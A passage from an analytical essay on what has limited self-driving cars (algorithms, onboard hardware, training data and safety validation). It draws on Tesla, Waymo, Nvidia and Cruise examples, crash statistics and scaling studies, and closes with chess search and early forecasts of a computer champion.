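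On the April call, Musk said validation was the limiting factor for expanding the service. He also described cars that were too cautious to cross a railway line, or that waited at a red light that never changed. These sound more like software problems than a shortage of computing power. Tesla evidently thought so too, because it rewrote much of the software for the same computer. It began sending the rewrite, version 15, to customers in North America on 21 November.

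Tesla has nevertheless kept revising Hardware 4. In January 2026, according to Electrek, Tesla began fitting a version that appears to have three main chips. Another version, planned for 2027, will have twice the memory but only about 10% more speed and bandwidth. By the formula above, the 2027 version could run a 2-gigabyte network about 123 times per second instead of 112, and a 4-gigabyte network only about 62 times. Extra memory is mainly useful for holding bigger networks, so Tesla probably expects to need them. Electrek suspects that Hardware 4, like Hardware 3, will prove inadequate.

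Musk says that Hardware 4 can drive far more safely than a person and that cars do not need AI5 yet. He made similar claims about the two previous computers, so this claim is weak evidence. Tesla's driverless miles are better evidence, but they come from a few cities where Tesla had checked the service before removing the supervisors.

For Tesla, algorithms were the main limit from 2016 until at least 2023, because none of its software could drive unsupervised on any computer. Hardware has also been a limit for Hardware 3 cars since Tesla adopted large transformers, and those cars' cameras may be another. Data was probably less of a limit, because Tesla had recorded more driving than a network small enough to run in its cars could use. Validation became a limit only around 2026, once Hardware 4 cars could drive without supervision. The lag for Hardware 4 is about three years, measured to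 the first driverless taxi rides. The lag for Tesla's 2016 claim about Hardware 2 is ten years and still growing.

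## Driving data and model size: what the scaling studies show

In January 2026, Musk wrote that Tesla would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data to make unsupervised driving safe, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

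Musk didn't explain where the figure came from. By then, researchers at Waymo and Nvidia had measured how driving networks improve with more data, weights and compute. Their results make any single number of miles hard to defend, because the data a network needs depends on its size and on which recordings its developers choose.

### Waymo's study of prediction and planning

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks on recordings of people driving Waymo's cars, excluding all miles the cars drove themselves. The recordings cover 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. Much of the driving was probably in cities, since the average speed was about 12.5 miles per hour.

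Each network received five seconds of history and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The history listed the position, speed, heading and size of each road user, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but contained no images. For each half-second step, the network gave a probability to every movement in a fixed list, picked one for each road user, and continued from there, much as a language model writes text.

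During training, the penalty for each prediction was −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to what the road user actually did. The penalty is 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. The loss is the average penalty.

The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples. With a fixed budget, a very large network sees too few examples, and a very small one cannot learn much from the many it sees. The team therefore set seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest, and trained networks of different sizes at each. The sizes ranged from 0.9 million to 118 million weights. For each budget they fitted a U-shaped curve to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size. They found the best number of examples in the same way. As compute C grew, the best values grew as

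model size ∝ C^0.63 and number of examples ∝ C^0.44.

Suppose the best network for some budget has 10 million weights and trains on 100 million examples. With ten times the compute, the model should be 10^0.63 = 4.3 times larger and the dataset 10^0.44 = 2.8 times larger, which gives 43 million weights and about 280 million examples. (These factors multiply to 12 instead of 10 because the team fitted the exponents separately, with margins of 0.08 and 0.06.) Another tenfold increase would raise these to about 180 million weights and 760 million examples. Waymo's whole dataset had 541 million examples, many of them overlapping because the team cut about nine from each 30-second recording.

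### Why the best driving models are small

At equal training compute, the best language model has about 50 times as many weights as the best driving model, which is trained on more data instead. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful. If nearly every example shows a car going straight, a network has to process many examples to learn what happens when a cyclist swerves.

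They also suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language does, which would favour small models even if there were no long tail. They didn't test either explanation. One way to do so would be to add more rare situations to the training data and see whether the best model size changes. They cite an earlier finding that the best model sizes for different kinds of data, such as text and images, differ by a factor of 10 to 100 at the same compute, so driving may not be unusual enough to need the long-tail explanation.

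The loss fell smoothly as compute grew, but the fitted curve matched the results much better when it included a floor that no amount of compute would remove. The floor may exist because people's behaviour is unpredictable. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes from the limited dataset, the overlapping examples and the basic description of the scene given to the networks. If the description is the cause, better perception would lower the floor even though more compute would not.

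### Driving in simulation

A network that predicts recorded traffic well may still drive badly, because its own actions change what happens next. The team therefore gave each network a route, briefly retrained it to plan for Waymo's car alone, and let it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others reacted to the car.

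Ten times a second, the network proposed 128 paths. Software picked one that was close to the rest and made good progress, and the car followed it until the next set. The car failed a test if it caused a collision or if it covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute rose.

In *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, Waymo took this to suggest that more data and compute can improve driving on real roads. That seems likely, but Baniodeh and colleagues write that their compute budgets covered too narrow a range to establish a formula for failures. Two of their three kinds of failure also measure how closely the car matched a human driver's progress, which is not the same as safety.

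The bigger limit is that the networks took as input objects that other software had already detected. If that software misses a pedestrian, making the planning network larger will not correct the error. The study therefore measures how scale affects prediction and planning, but not perception.

### Perception from camera and lidar data

Another Waymo team has since studied perception. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 25 million to 483 million weights to draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in camera, lidar and radar data. They had up to 50 million examples, from 169,000 hours of driving. That was too much to label by hand, so the team trained a separate network on hand-labelled recordings and used it to label the rest. Unlike a car on the road, this network could use later moments in a recording, when a distant object had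 come closer.

Larger networks and more data both reduced the error, but with clearer diminishing returns than researchers usually report for language models. Li and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to the quality of the automatic labels, the repetitiveness of driving and, for model size, the parts of the network that they had not enlarged. At a fixed compute budget, a smaller network trained on more data did better than a larger one trained on less.

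They also tested how much each stage of training helped a network of 96 million weights. The scores are out of 100 and reward finding objects, not imagining them, and getting their direction right:

| Training before the final stage on benchmark data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.8 |
| 50 million examples, mostly labelled automatically | 71.5 |
| The same, then 600,000 hand-labelled recordings | 75.7 |

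The hand-labelled recordings improved performance almost as much as the main dataset, which was about 80 times larger. Some of this gain may come from the extra training, but the result suggests that good labels were scarcer than driving data.

The study used more than 10²² FLOP in total, about 20,000 times as much as one AlexNet training run. This would have taken over 300 years on AlexNet's two graphics cards. A university laboratory in 2012 therefore could not have done perception research on this scale, even with all of Waymo's recordings. But driverless cars did not require such research, since Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver by 2020.

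### Nvidia's study of camera images

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues studied a network that plans a path directly from camera images. They made ten training sets from Nvidia's recordings in more than ten countries, each twice as long as the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours. Their main network had 18 million weights and used images from one forward-facing camera. They measured the distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the human driver's actual position at that time.

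Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by less than 3%. Across all ten sets, the error followed

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × H^−0.396,

where H is hours of driving and an error of 1 is what the network achieved with 16 hours. Naumann and colleagues used their fit to estimate how much more driving would be needed beyond 8,192 hours:

| Further reduction in error | Extra hours of driving |
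|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 |
| 3% | 29,000 |
| 5% | 273,000 |

By the same formula, even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. The estimates of how much data is needed may also be too low. When fitted to the sets of up to 2,048 hours, the formula predicted that about 4,800 hours would reach the error that actually took 8,192.

The team then tried a network with 31.5 million weights. It needed about 3,000 hours of driving data to match what the smaller network had achieved with 8,192, or 63% less. For lane changes, which made up 3% of the recordings, it needed 78% less. A company that had tested only the smaller network might have concluded that it needed hundreds of thousands more hours of driving, when a larger network would have helped much sooner. This result also makes it more plausible that Tesla had more data than its onboard networks could use.

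The team also tested the networks in simulation, on two motorway routes with little traffic, and measured how far the car got before it left the road. Here, however, the distance rose only up to 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Making the planning part of the network larger did not help, and neither did making the training images look more like the simulator's.

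Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the scarcity of recoveries from mistakes in recordings of good drivers, a problem Pomerleau had also met with ALVINN. More hours of good driving add few recoveries, so they propose, as Pomerleau did, creating recoveries and adding them to the training data.

It isn't clear why Waymo's networks kept improving in simulation and Nvidia's did not. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found a mismatch between how well networks predicted and how well they drove because they had compared networks of different designs, but Nvidia's networks levelled off even when only the amount of data changed. A more likely reason is that Waymo's networks received a list of objects, which looks much the same in a simulator as on the road, while Nvidia's had to interpret artificial images. If so, perception, which Waymo's planning study left out,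 is harder to scale than planning.

### Getting large models into the car

These studies would matter less if cars could not run networks large enough to benefit. Planning networks are the easier kind to fit on a car's computer. At one byte per weight, the largest in Waymo's study takes 118 megabytes, which is modest even for the onboard computers in Tesla's cars. A small planning network can also do better by proposing more paths. Baniodeh and colleagues found that it could match a larger network that proposed few, up to a point beyond which the larger network made better use of the same inference compute.

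Waymo's best models are much larger. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car in real time, or even in a data centre over the hundreds of millions of miles that the company simulates. Waymo therefore distils them into smaller "student" models.

Distillation works because a teacher's answer contains more information than a recording. Suppose a car approaches a junction and the recording shows that it waited. The teacher might give waiting a probability of 70%, creeping forward 28% and turning at once 2%. A student trained to match all three numbers learns that creeping forward was also reasonable but turning at once was not, which the recording doesn't show. The teacher can also label recordings that nobody has labelled.

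Li and colleagues measured how much distillation helps perception. They trained a student with 25 million weights mostly on the teacher's output and then on human labels. It scored 4.7% better than an identical network trained for just as long on human labels alone, which is a useful but fairly small gain. Without distillation, their largest network, with 483 million weights, scored 78.3 and the one with 25 million scored 47.8, so a student probably can't recover most of what a larger network offers.

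The vision-language models that give hints to Waymo's faster networks are too slow for real-time control because they must read their weights again for each piece of a word they write. On one of Tesla's Hardware 4 chips, a model with 10 billion one-byte weights would need over two seconds to write 50 word pieces. A car at 108 km/h would travel about 67 metres in that time. Waymo also says these models lack spatial awareness.

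The slower model's hints can still be valuable. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, and the fast network could treat that lane as safe. The slower model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. It is based on Google's Gemini, which learned about fires from sources other than driving. Such general knowledge can partly replace recorded driving, because Waymo doesn't have to record a burning vehicle before its cars can recognise one.

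### Tesla's miles and Waymo's

Tesla has far more driving to draw on than anyone else. In its 2016 *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Tesla expected that regulators worldwide would require about 6 billion miles before approving self-driving cars. Its cars were then covering just over 3 million miles a day. By September 2025, customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with FSD, according to CleanTechnica. Carscoops reported that the total passed Musk's new figure of 10 billion in 2026, including 3.7 billion in cities, and that the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day.

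The 2016 figure was the mileage expected to satisfy regulators, while the 2026 figure was the mileage expected to train the software. Neither forecast has come true for customers' cars, which still needed supervision in December 2026. Electrek doubts that any mileage would be enough by itself and points out that not all data is equally useful. But Musk called the miles necessary rather than sufficient, and Tesla began giving driverless taxi rides in a few cities in 2026.

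The argument for a huge fleet is that it finds rare events. Suppose a kind of event happens once in 10 million miles. Waymo's 5.6 million miles of recordings would more likely than not contain no example of it, while Tesla's customers would encounter about three a day with FSD switched on. One kind of event this rare hardly matters, but if there are a thousand kinds, a car will encounter one of them every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for a typical driver.

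FSD miles are only part of what Tesla can record. Teslarati reports that Ashok Elluswamy said the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving each day. The recordings in Waymo's planning study total about 51 years. Tesla can train on only a small part of its fleet's data, so its software selects the most valuable samples.

Waymo's recordings contain more data per mile because they include lidar and radar readings. Waymo can also learn from the other road users its cars observe. When Baniodeh and colleagues removed the Waymo car's own movements from the training data, the networks could still predict how it would drive. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of a Waymo driver's own driving, although the same cars and sensors recorded both.

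Most of Waymo's mileage now comes from cars with no driver. Waymo argues that supervised miles can't replace these, because a supervisor may smooth over a difficult situation without noticing. When a Tesla owner takes the wheel, the recording shows where the owner lost confidence in the software, but not whether the software would have handled the situation. Waymo has an interest in making this argument, since it leads Tesla in driverless miles. But many of Tesla's miles probably do teach its software little, because a recording of FSD driving without trouble mostly shows what the software can already do.

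### More miles or better-chosen miles?

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how much careful selection could save. They began with a network trained on 1,000 ten-second clips and had about 31,500 more to choose from. They grouped these by city, ranked the clips within each group, and ran small training experiments to estimate how much each group would help. For n clips from a group, they assumed

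gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where a is the most that the group can add to the network's driving score and τ sets how quickly its value runs out. Their software then added clips one at a time, always from the group with the largest expected gain.

Suppose one city has a = 4 and τ = 500, and another has a = 6 and τ = 3,000. The first clip from a city adds about a/τ points, which is 0.008 in the first city and 0.002 in the second. The software would take about 700 clips from the first city before the next one there added no more than the first clip from the second. In the experiment, it started with Boston and Singapore, then moved on to Pittsburgh, and added Las Vegas late.

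About 720 clips chosen this way improved the network as much as 4,000 random ones. On another dataset, whose makers had already removed much of the routine driving, the method matched the result of training on all the clips while using 42% fewer. Picking the clips that the network was least certain about worked worse than picking at random.

These experiments used only about 90 hours of driving, so the savings could be quite different for Waymo or Tesla. But researchers have found something similar with much more data. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare situations helped more than adding random ones. Baniodeh and colleagues report that Zheng's dataset covered 30,000 hours.

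Better-chosen miles therefore seem to help more than additional ordinary miles, but a company can only choose from what its cars have recorded or its simulator can create. A large fleet is valuable mainly for finding rare events, and most of what it records is of little use for training. Musk's 10 billion miles may be a reasonable guess at how far a fleet has to drive to find enough rare events, but it is probably far too high as an estimate of how much driving a network should train on.

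All of these studies came after Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver, so they are better evidence of what limits further improvement than of what delayed the first driverless cars. Recordings of ordinary driving are no longer much of a limit, but examples of rare situations and good labels still are. Hardware is also a limit, because larger networks learn more from the same recordings but the onboard computer restricts their size, though distillation helps somewhat. Nvidia's results in simulation suggest that algorithms remain a limit where networks learn by copying good drivers. None of the studies tested whether validation is a limit, because they measured average errors and simulated failures, and a network can improve on both without anyone knowing how often it would cause a serious crash.

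## Showing that a driverless car is safe enough

McCarthy estimated in 1969 that it would take 25,000 car-years to show that a driverless car was five times safer than a human driver. At 10,000 miles a year, that is 250 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated the distance from crash statistics. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release, because people crash too rarely per mile. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, but Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, so there were only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

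### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car has a probability F of causing a death in any given mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer has to drive far enough that a car with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − F)^n equal to 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

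For 95% confidence and the human rate, the numerator is about −3 and the denominator is −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive that far. With one death along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

A clean record of this length shows only that the car is probably no worse than people. Estimating its actual death rate takes much longer, because the number of deaths varies by chance. If x deaths are expected, the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of x. A margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

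Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so all the distances are about 70 times shorter:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate a rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
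| Detect that a car is safer than human drivers, if its rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

(The last row allows a 20% chance of missing the difference.)

The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100 cars is a small fleet. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how a developer could justify putting a large fleet on the road in the first place. Regulators have the same difficulty with a new type of airliner. They know that most earlier types were safe, but they have to decide whether the new one is safe before it carries passengers.

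Strigini also thinks it unrealistic to judge a car by its mileage alone, since developers have other grounds for confidence, such as tests of individual parts. But how much confidence a period of safe driving can give depends heavily on those other grounds.

Test fleets are still small. All the companies testing self-driving cars in California together drove just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that rate, they would take 30 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo now drives 9 million miles in just over two weeks because it runs a taxi service.

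### Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

Waymo began in 2009 as a project at Google. By the end of 2015, its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles under supervision and had 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. That was too few miles to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. In October 2015, the project gave its first driverless ride on public roads, to a blind man in Austin, and in 2017 it began regular tests with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix. Hawkins (2018) reports that Waymo then received California's first driverless permit, and that it limited the cars to five towns around its headquarters because it knew the area well.

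Waymo's public service began in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 cities by November 2026. In each new city, the company starts with trials on closed courses, then tests on public roads in stages.

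The driverless miles accumulated slowly at first. The Verge gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) the one for 2025, and Waymo those for 2026:

| Date | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Reported in December 2023 | 7.1 million |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| March 2026 | 220 million |
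| June 2026 | 271 million |

Waymo found that over the 271 million miles, its cars had about 183 crashes involving an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had. They had about three crashes involving a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo counts every such crash that involved contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault, except when the car was parked in a valid space.

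The comparison depends on the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Waymo bases this on police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

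The choice of neighbourhoods probably matters more. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But its estimate for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. An error in the San Francisco estimate would noticeably affect the overall result, though even a 65% reduction is a large improvement.

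The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower, and the rate for injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

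The IIHS study is limited by its reliance on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish none, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS concluded that the current data collection system is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

Critics also object to what the comparison omits. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to mapped urban roads as a weakness. Waymo's figures cover cities with little snow and do not adjust for the time of day. They also omit harm that doesn't involve a crash. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data.

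Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average car, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re suggests that this explains little of the difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

### What the miles can show about deaths

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is for a car only 20% safer than human drivers. Waymo's improvement is much bigger, so it takes fewer miles to detect. Suppose a car has 80% fewer crashes of some kind, the fivefold improvement in McCarthy's example. Over a distance in which human drivers would average 6.3 such crashes, they would have two or fewer only 5% of the time, while the safer car would have two or fewer about 87% of the time. Two or fewer crashes over that distance would therefore be good evidence that the car is safer.

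This gives the following distances, using Waymo's estimates of the human rate for injuries and the national rate for deaths:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Distance needed | When Waymo reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1.7 million miles | By 2023 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 30 million miles | Second half of 2024 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 580 million miles | About the end of 2027, at 4 million miles a week |

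The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and it says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in them. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so anywhere from zero to about three were fatal. If none were, the record would almost meet Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, but if three were, it would be consistent with a death rate well above the human one. The national rate is also an imperfect standard, because it includes motorways and country roads.

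The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, since many of the same crashes cause both. But this inference could fail if driverless cars had a rare fault of their own that killed people without first causing many injuries.

Kalra and Paddock's formulas also assume that the car stays the same as the miles add up, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo drove more than half of the 271 million miles after September 2025, so the total mostly reflects recent versions, but a new version could still introduce a fault that the earlier miles would not have revealed. Restarting the count with each release would avoid this problem, but then no version would accumulate enough miles to estimate its fatality rate.

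### How rare failures stop a service

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too. According to Cruise, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV wrote in its order that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement when they met the day after the crash. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city and that its chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up the taxi business in December 2024.

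One crash is very little evidence of a car's injury rate, so the DMV could not have based its decision on the kind of statistics Kalra and Paddock describe. It acted on what the car had done and on whether it could trust Cruise's account. Driving more miles would not have helped Cruise much with either.

Waymo's freeway problems are a better example of a technical failure. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it prioritised avoiding a different hazard, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In June Waymo filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that service resumed first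 in Phoenix.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closed section, on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. Nobody was hurt in the incidents on Route 101, and Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets.

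Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes does not address the DMV's concern, because the comparison excludes freeways. Even a good freeway crash record might not have satisfied the DMV, because a car that drives past workers in a closed lane is dangerous even if it hits no one. The DMV also said Waymo's earlier corrections had not solved the problem.

ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The formula for deaths also applies here, with encounters in place of miles. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in a thousand. It is still testing on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, so it can collect some of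 these encounters on the road. It could also simulate them, if the DMV accepted the results.

### Can compute buy validation?

The simplest driving simulator replays a recording while new software controls the car. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so if the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit the car. Waymo therefore uses a simulator in which other road users react. The simulator can also change the weather or time of day in a recorded scene and generate matching camera and lidar data.

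This can save an enormous amount of driving. Suppose that another vehicle cuts across several lanes in front of the car once in 100,000 miles. Meeting 10,000 such cases on the road would take a billion miles, but a data centre can generate them without anyone driving. The developer can then estimate the overall crash rate by adding up, over all kinds of situation,

how often the situation occurs × how often the car crashes in it.

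Simulation can supply the second number, but the first has to come from real roads. The sum also leaves out any situation nobody thought to include. If the missing situations account for half of all deaths, the estimate will be half the true rate, however many miles the company simulates. More compute reduces the error from having too few examples, but it does not correct a simulator that misrepresents the world.

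Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the road miles can't yet supply. But the simulations cover only crashes that people had, so they don't test for mistakes that people rarely make, such as dragging a pedestrian after a collision.

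Simulating billions of miles also produces more driving than people can review. Waymo uses a program called the Critic to search real and simulated driving for poor decisions, including unsafe manoeuvres, traffic violations and uncomfortable braking. When the Critic finds a poor decision in real driving, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version only after a separate safety review.

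The driving software, the simulator and the Critic are all based on the same large model. This probably makes them cheaper to build, but it makes the simulator and the Critic less independent as checks on the driving software. If the model misinterprets an unusual kind of road closure, the car may drive into one, the simulator may never generate one, and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo also uses other checks, such as human review and a separate program in the car that tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

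Waymo says that simulation, like supervised driving, cannot replace driverless miles, and the freeway incidents support this. Although Waymo was simulating tens of billions of miles, its cars drove into closed lanes, even after it had tried to correct the problem. Compute can therefore help with validation, but mostly for situations that a company already knows about.

### Time spent improving and time spent proving

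Five years passed between the first driverless ride in 2015 and a public service in 2020, and Waymo took several more to reach most of its present cities. Much of that time seems to have gone to validation, since Waymo spent it collecting miles on the road, but those miles also revealed faults that Waymo then had to correct.

One way to separate the two is to imagine that Google had received flawless software at the end of 2015. Its 55 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would have covered 12 million miles a year. They would have reached Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 3.9 million miles for injuries in about four months. Reaching the minimum for deaths would have taken 23 years, though a company with flawless software would surely have bought more cars.

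If regulators and the public were willing to accept good evidence on injuries, most of the five years went into improving the system, because proof would have taken months. If they had insisted on direct evidence about deaths, no company could have started a service by 2020. Waymo started in small areas and expanded as the evidence grew, so it could collect the proof while carrying passengers, at some risk to them and to other road users. Kalra and Paddock had recommended a similar approach, with pilot schemes and rules that change as the evidence comes in.

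The interruptions to the freeway service can also be divided into waits for improvement and waits for proof. Waymo paused the service in May to improve its software, which it knew had a fault. The November bar also began as a wait for improvement, because the correction had not worked. Once Waymo has a better correction, any further wait will be for proof that the cars are safe enough.

For Waymo, algorithms were probably the main limit until 2020, and they are again the first limit on freeways. Since 2020, validation has limited how quickly the service could expand, and under a strict standard for deaths it would have prevented expansion altogether. Data has been a limit mainly for rare situations, such as closed freeway lanes. Hardware probably limited Waymo less than it limited Tesla, because Waymo could put expensive computers and sensors in a small fleet of taxis. More compute for simulation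 would help with validation, but it cannot replace the hundreds of millions of real miles needed to measure deaths.

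## Chess and Go: forecasts from search speed

Chess and Go show the separate effects of hardware and algorithms more clearly than driving does, because validation and data constrain progress much less. A chess program can play thousands of games in a week without endangering anyone, whereas Waymo needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show how safe its cars are. The two games also have complete, fixed rules, so a program needs few recorded examples or none.

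### What one more move costs

Most chess programs choose a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. The program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on. A ply is one move by one side. At some depth the program stops and scores each position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the values of the pieces (one point for a pawn, three for a knight) and adjusts for factors such as king safety. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

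An average chess position has about 38 legal moves, so each additional ply of search multiplies the number of positions by about 38. According to *a short history of computer chess*, early computers could score about 500 positions per second, or 90,000 in the three minutes available for a tournament move. That was enough to search three plies and play like a novice. Searching a fourth ply required a computer 30 times faster.

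Alpha-beta pruning slows this growth by skipping moves that can't affect the choice. Suppose the program has found that move A wins a pawn, and the first reply it examines to move B wins its queen. It can drop B, because the opponent's other replies could only make B worse. If the program examines the best moves first, it has to search only about the square root of the full number of positions. A 12-ply search then takes about 38⁶, or 3 billion, positions instead of 38¹², or 10¹⁹. Each further ply multiplies the work by about 6.

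### What a faster computer was worth

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player whose rating is D points above an opponent's should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

In the late 1970s, the builder of Belle, a chess machine at Bell Labs, had copies of its program play each other at different search depths. The copy that searched three plies scored 4 out of 20 against the copy that searched four, a gap of about 240 rating points. In later measurements, an extra ply added 200 to 300 points, as the engineer Feng-hsiung Hsu recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007).

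A tenfold speed-up lets a program search about 1.26 plies deeper, so these figures imply a gain of 250 to 380 points. Hsu's team at IBM made a lower estimate when it planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997. It expected 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, according to Thompson and colleagues, whose own data on programs from 1957 to 2019 give 242. Programmers also improved their software during those years, so faster hardware probably doesn't account for all of that gain.

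No single figure holds at every speed. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), a LessWrong user ran Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, with less and less computing per move:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain from eight times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 2,238 | |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 564 |
| 546,100 | 3,097 | 295 |
| 4,369,100 | 3,268 | 171 |

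A forecaster who extrapolated the gain measured on a slow machine would therefore have expected too much from a fast one.

### Forecasts of a machine champion

The best-known forecast came in 1957, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. The forecast contained no hardware figure. Their reasoning, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), rested on the speed of research at the time. The forecast was 30 years too early. In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

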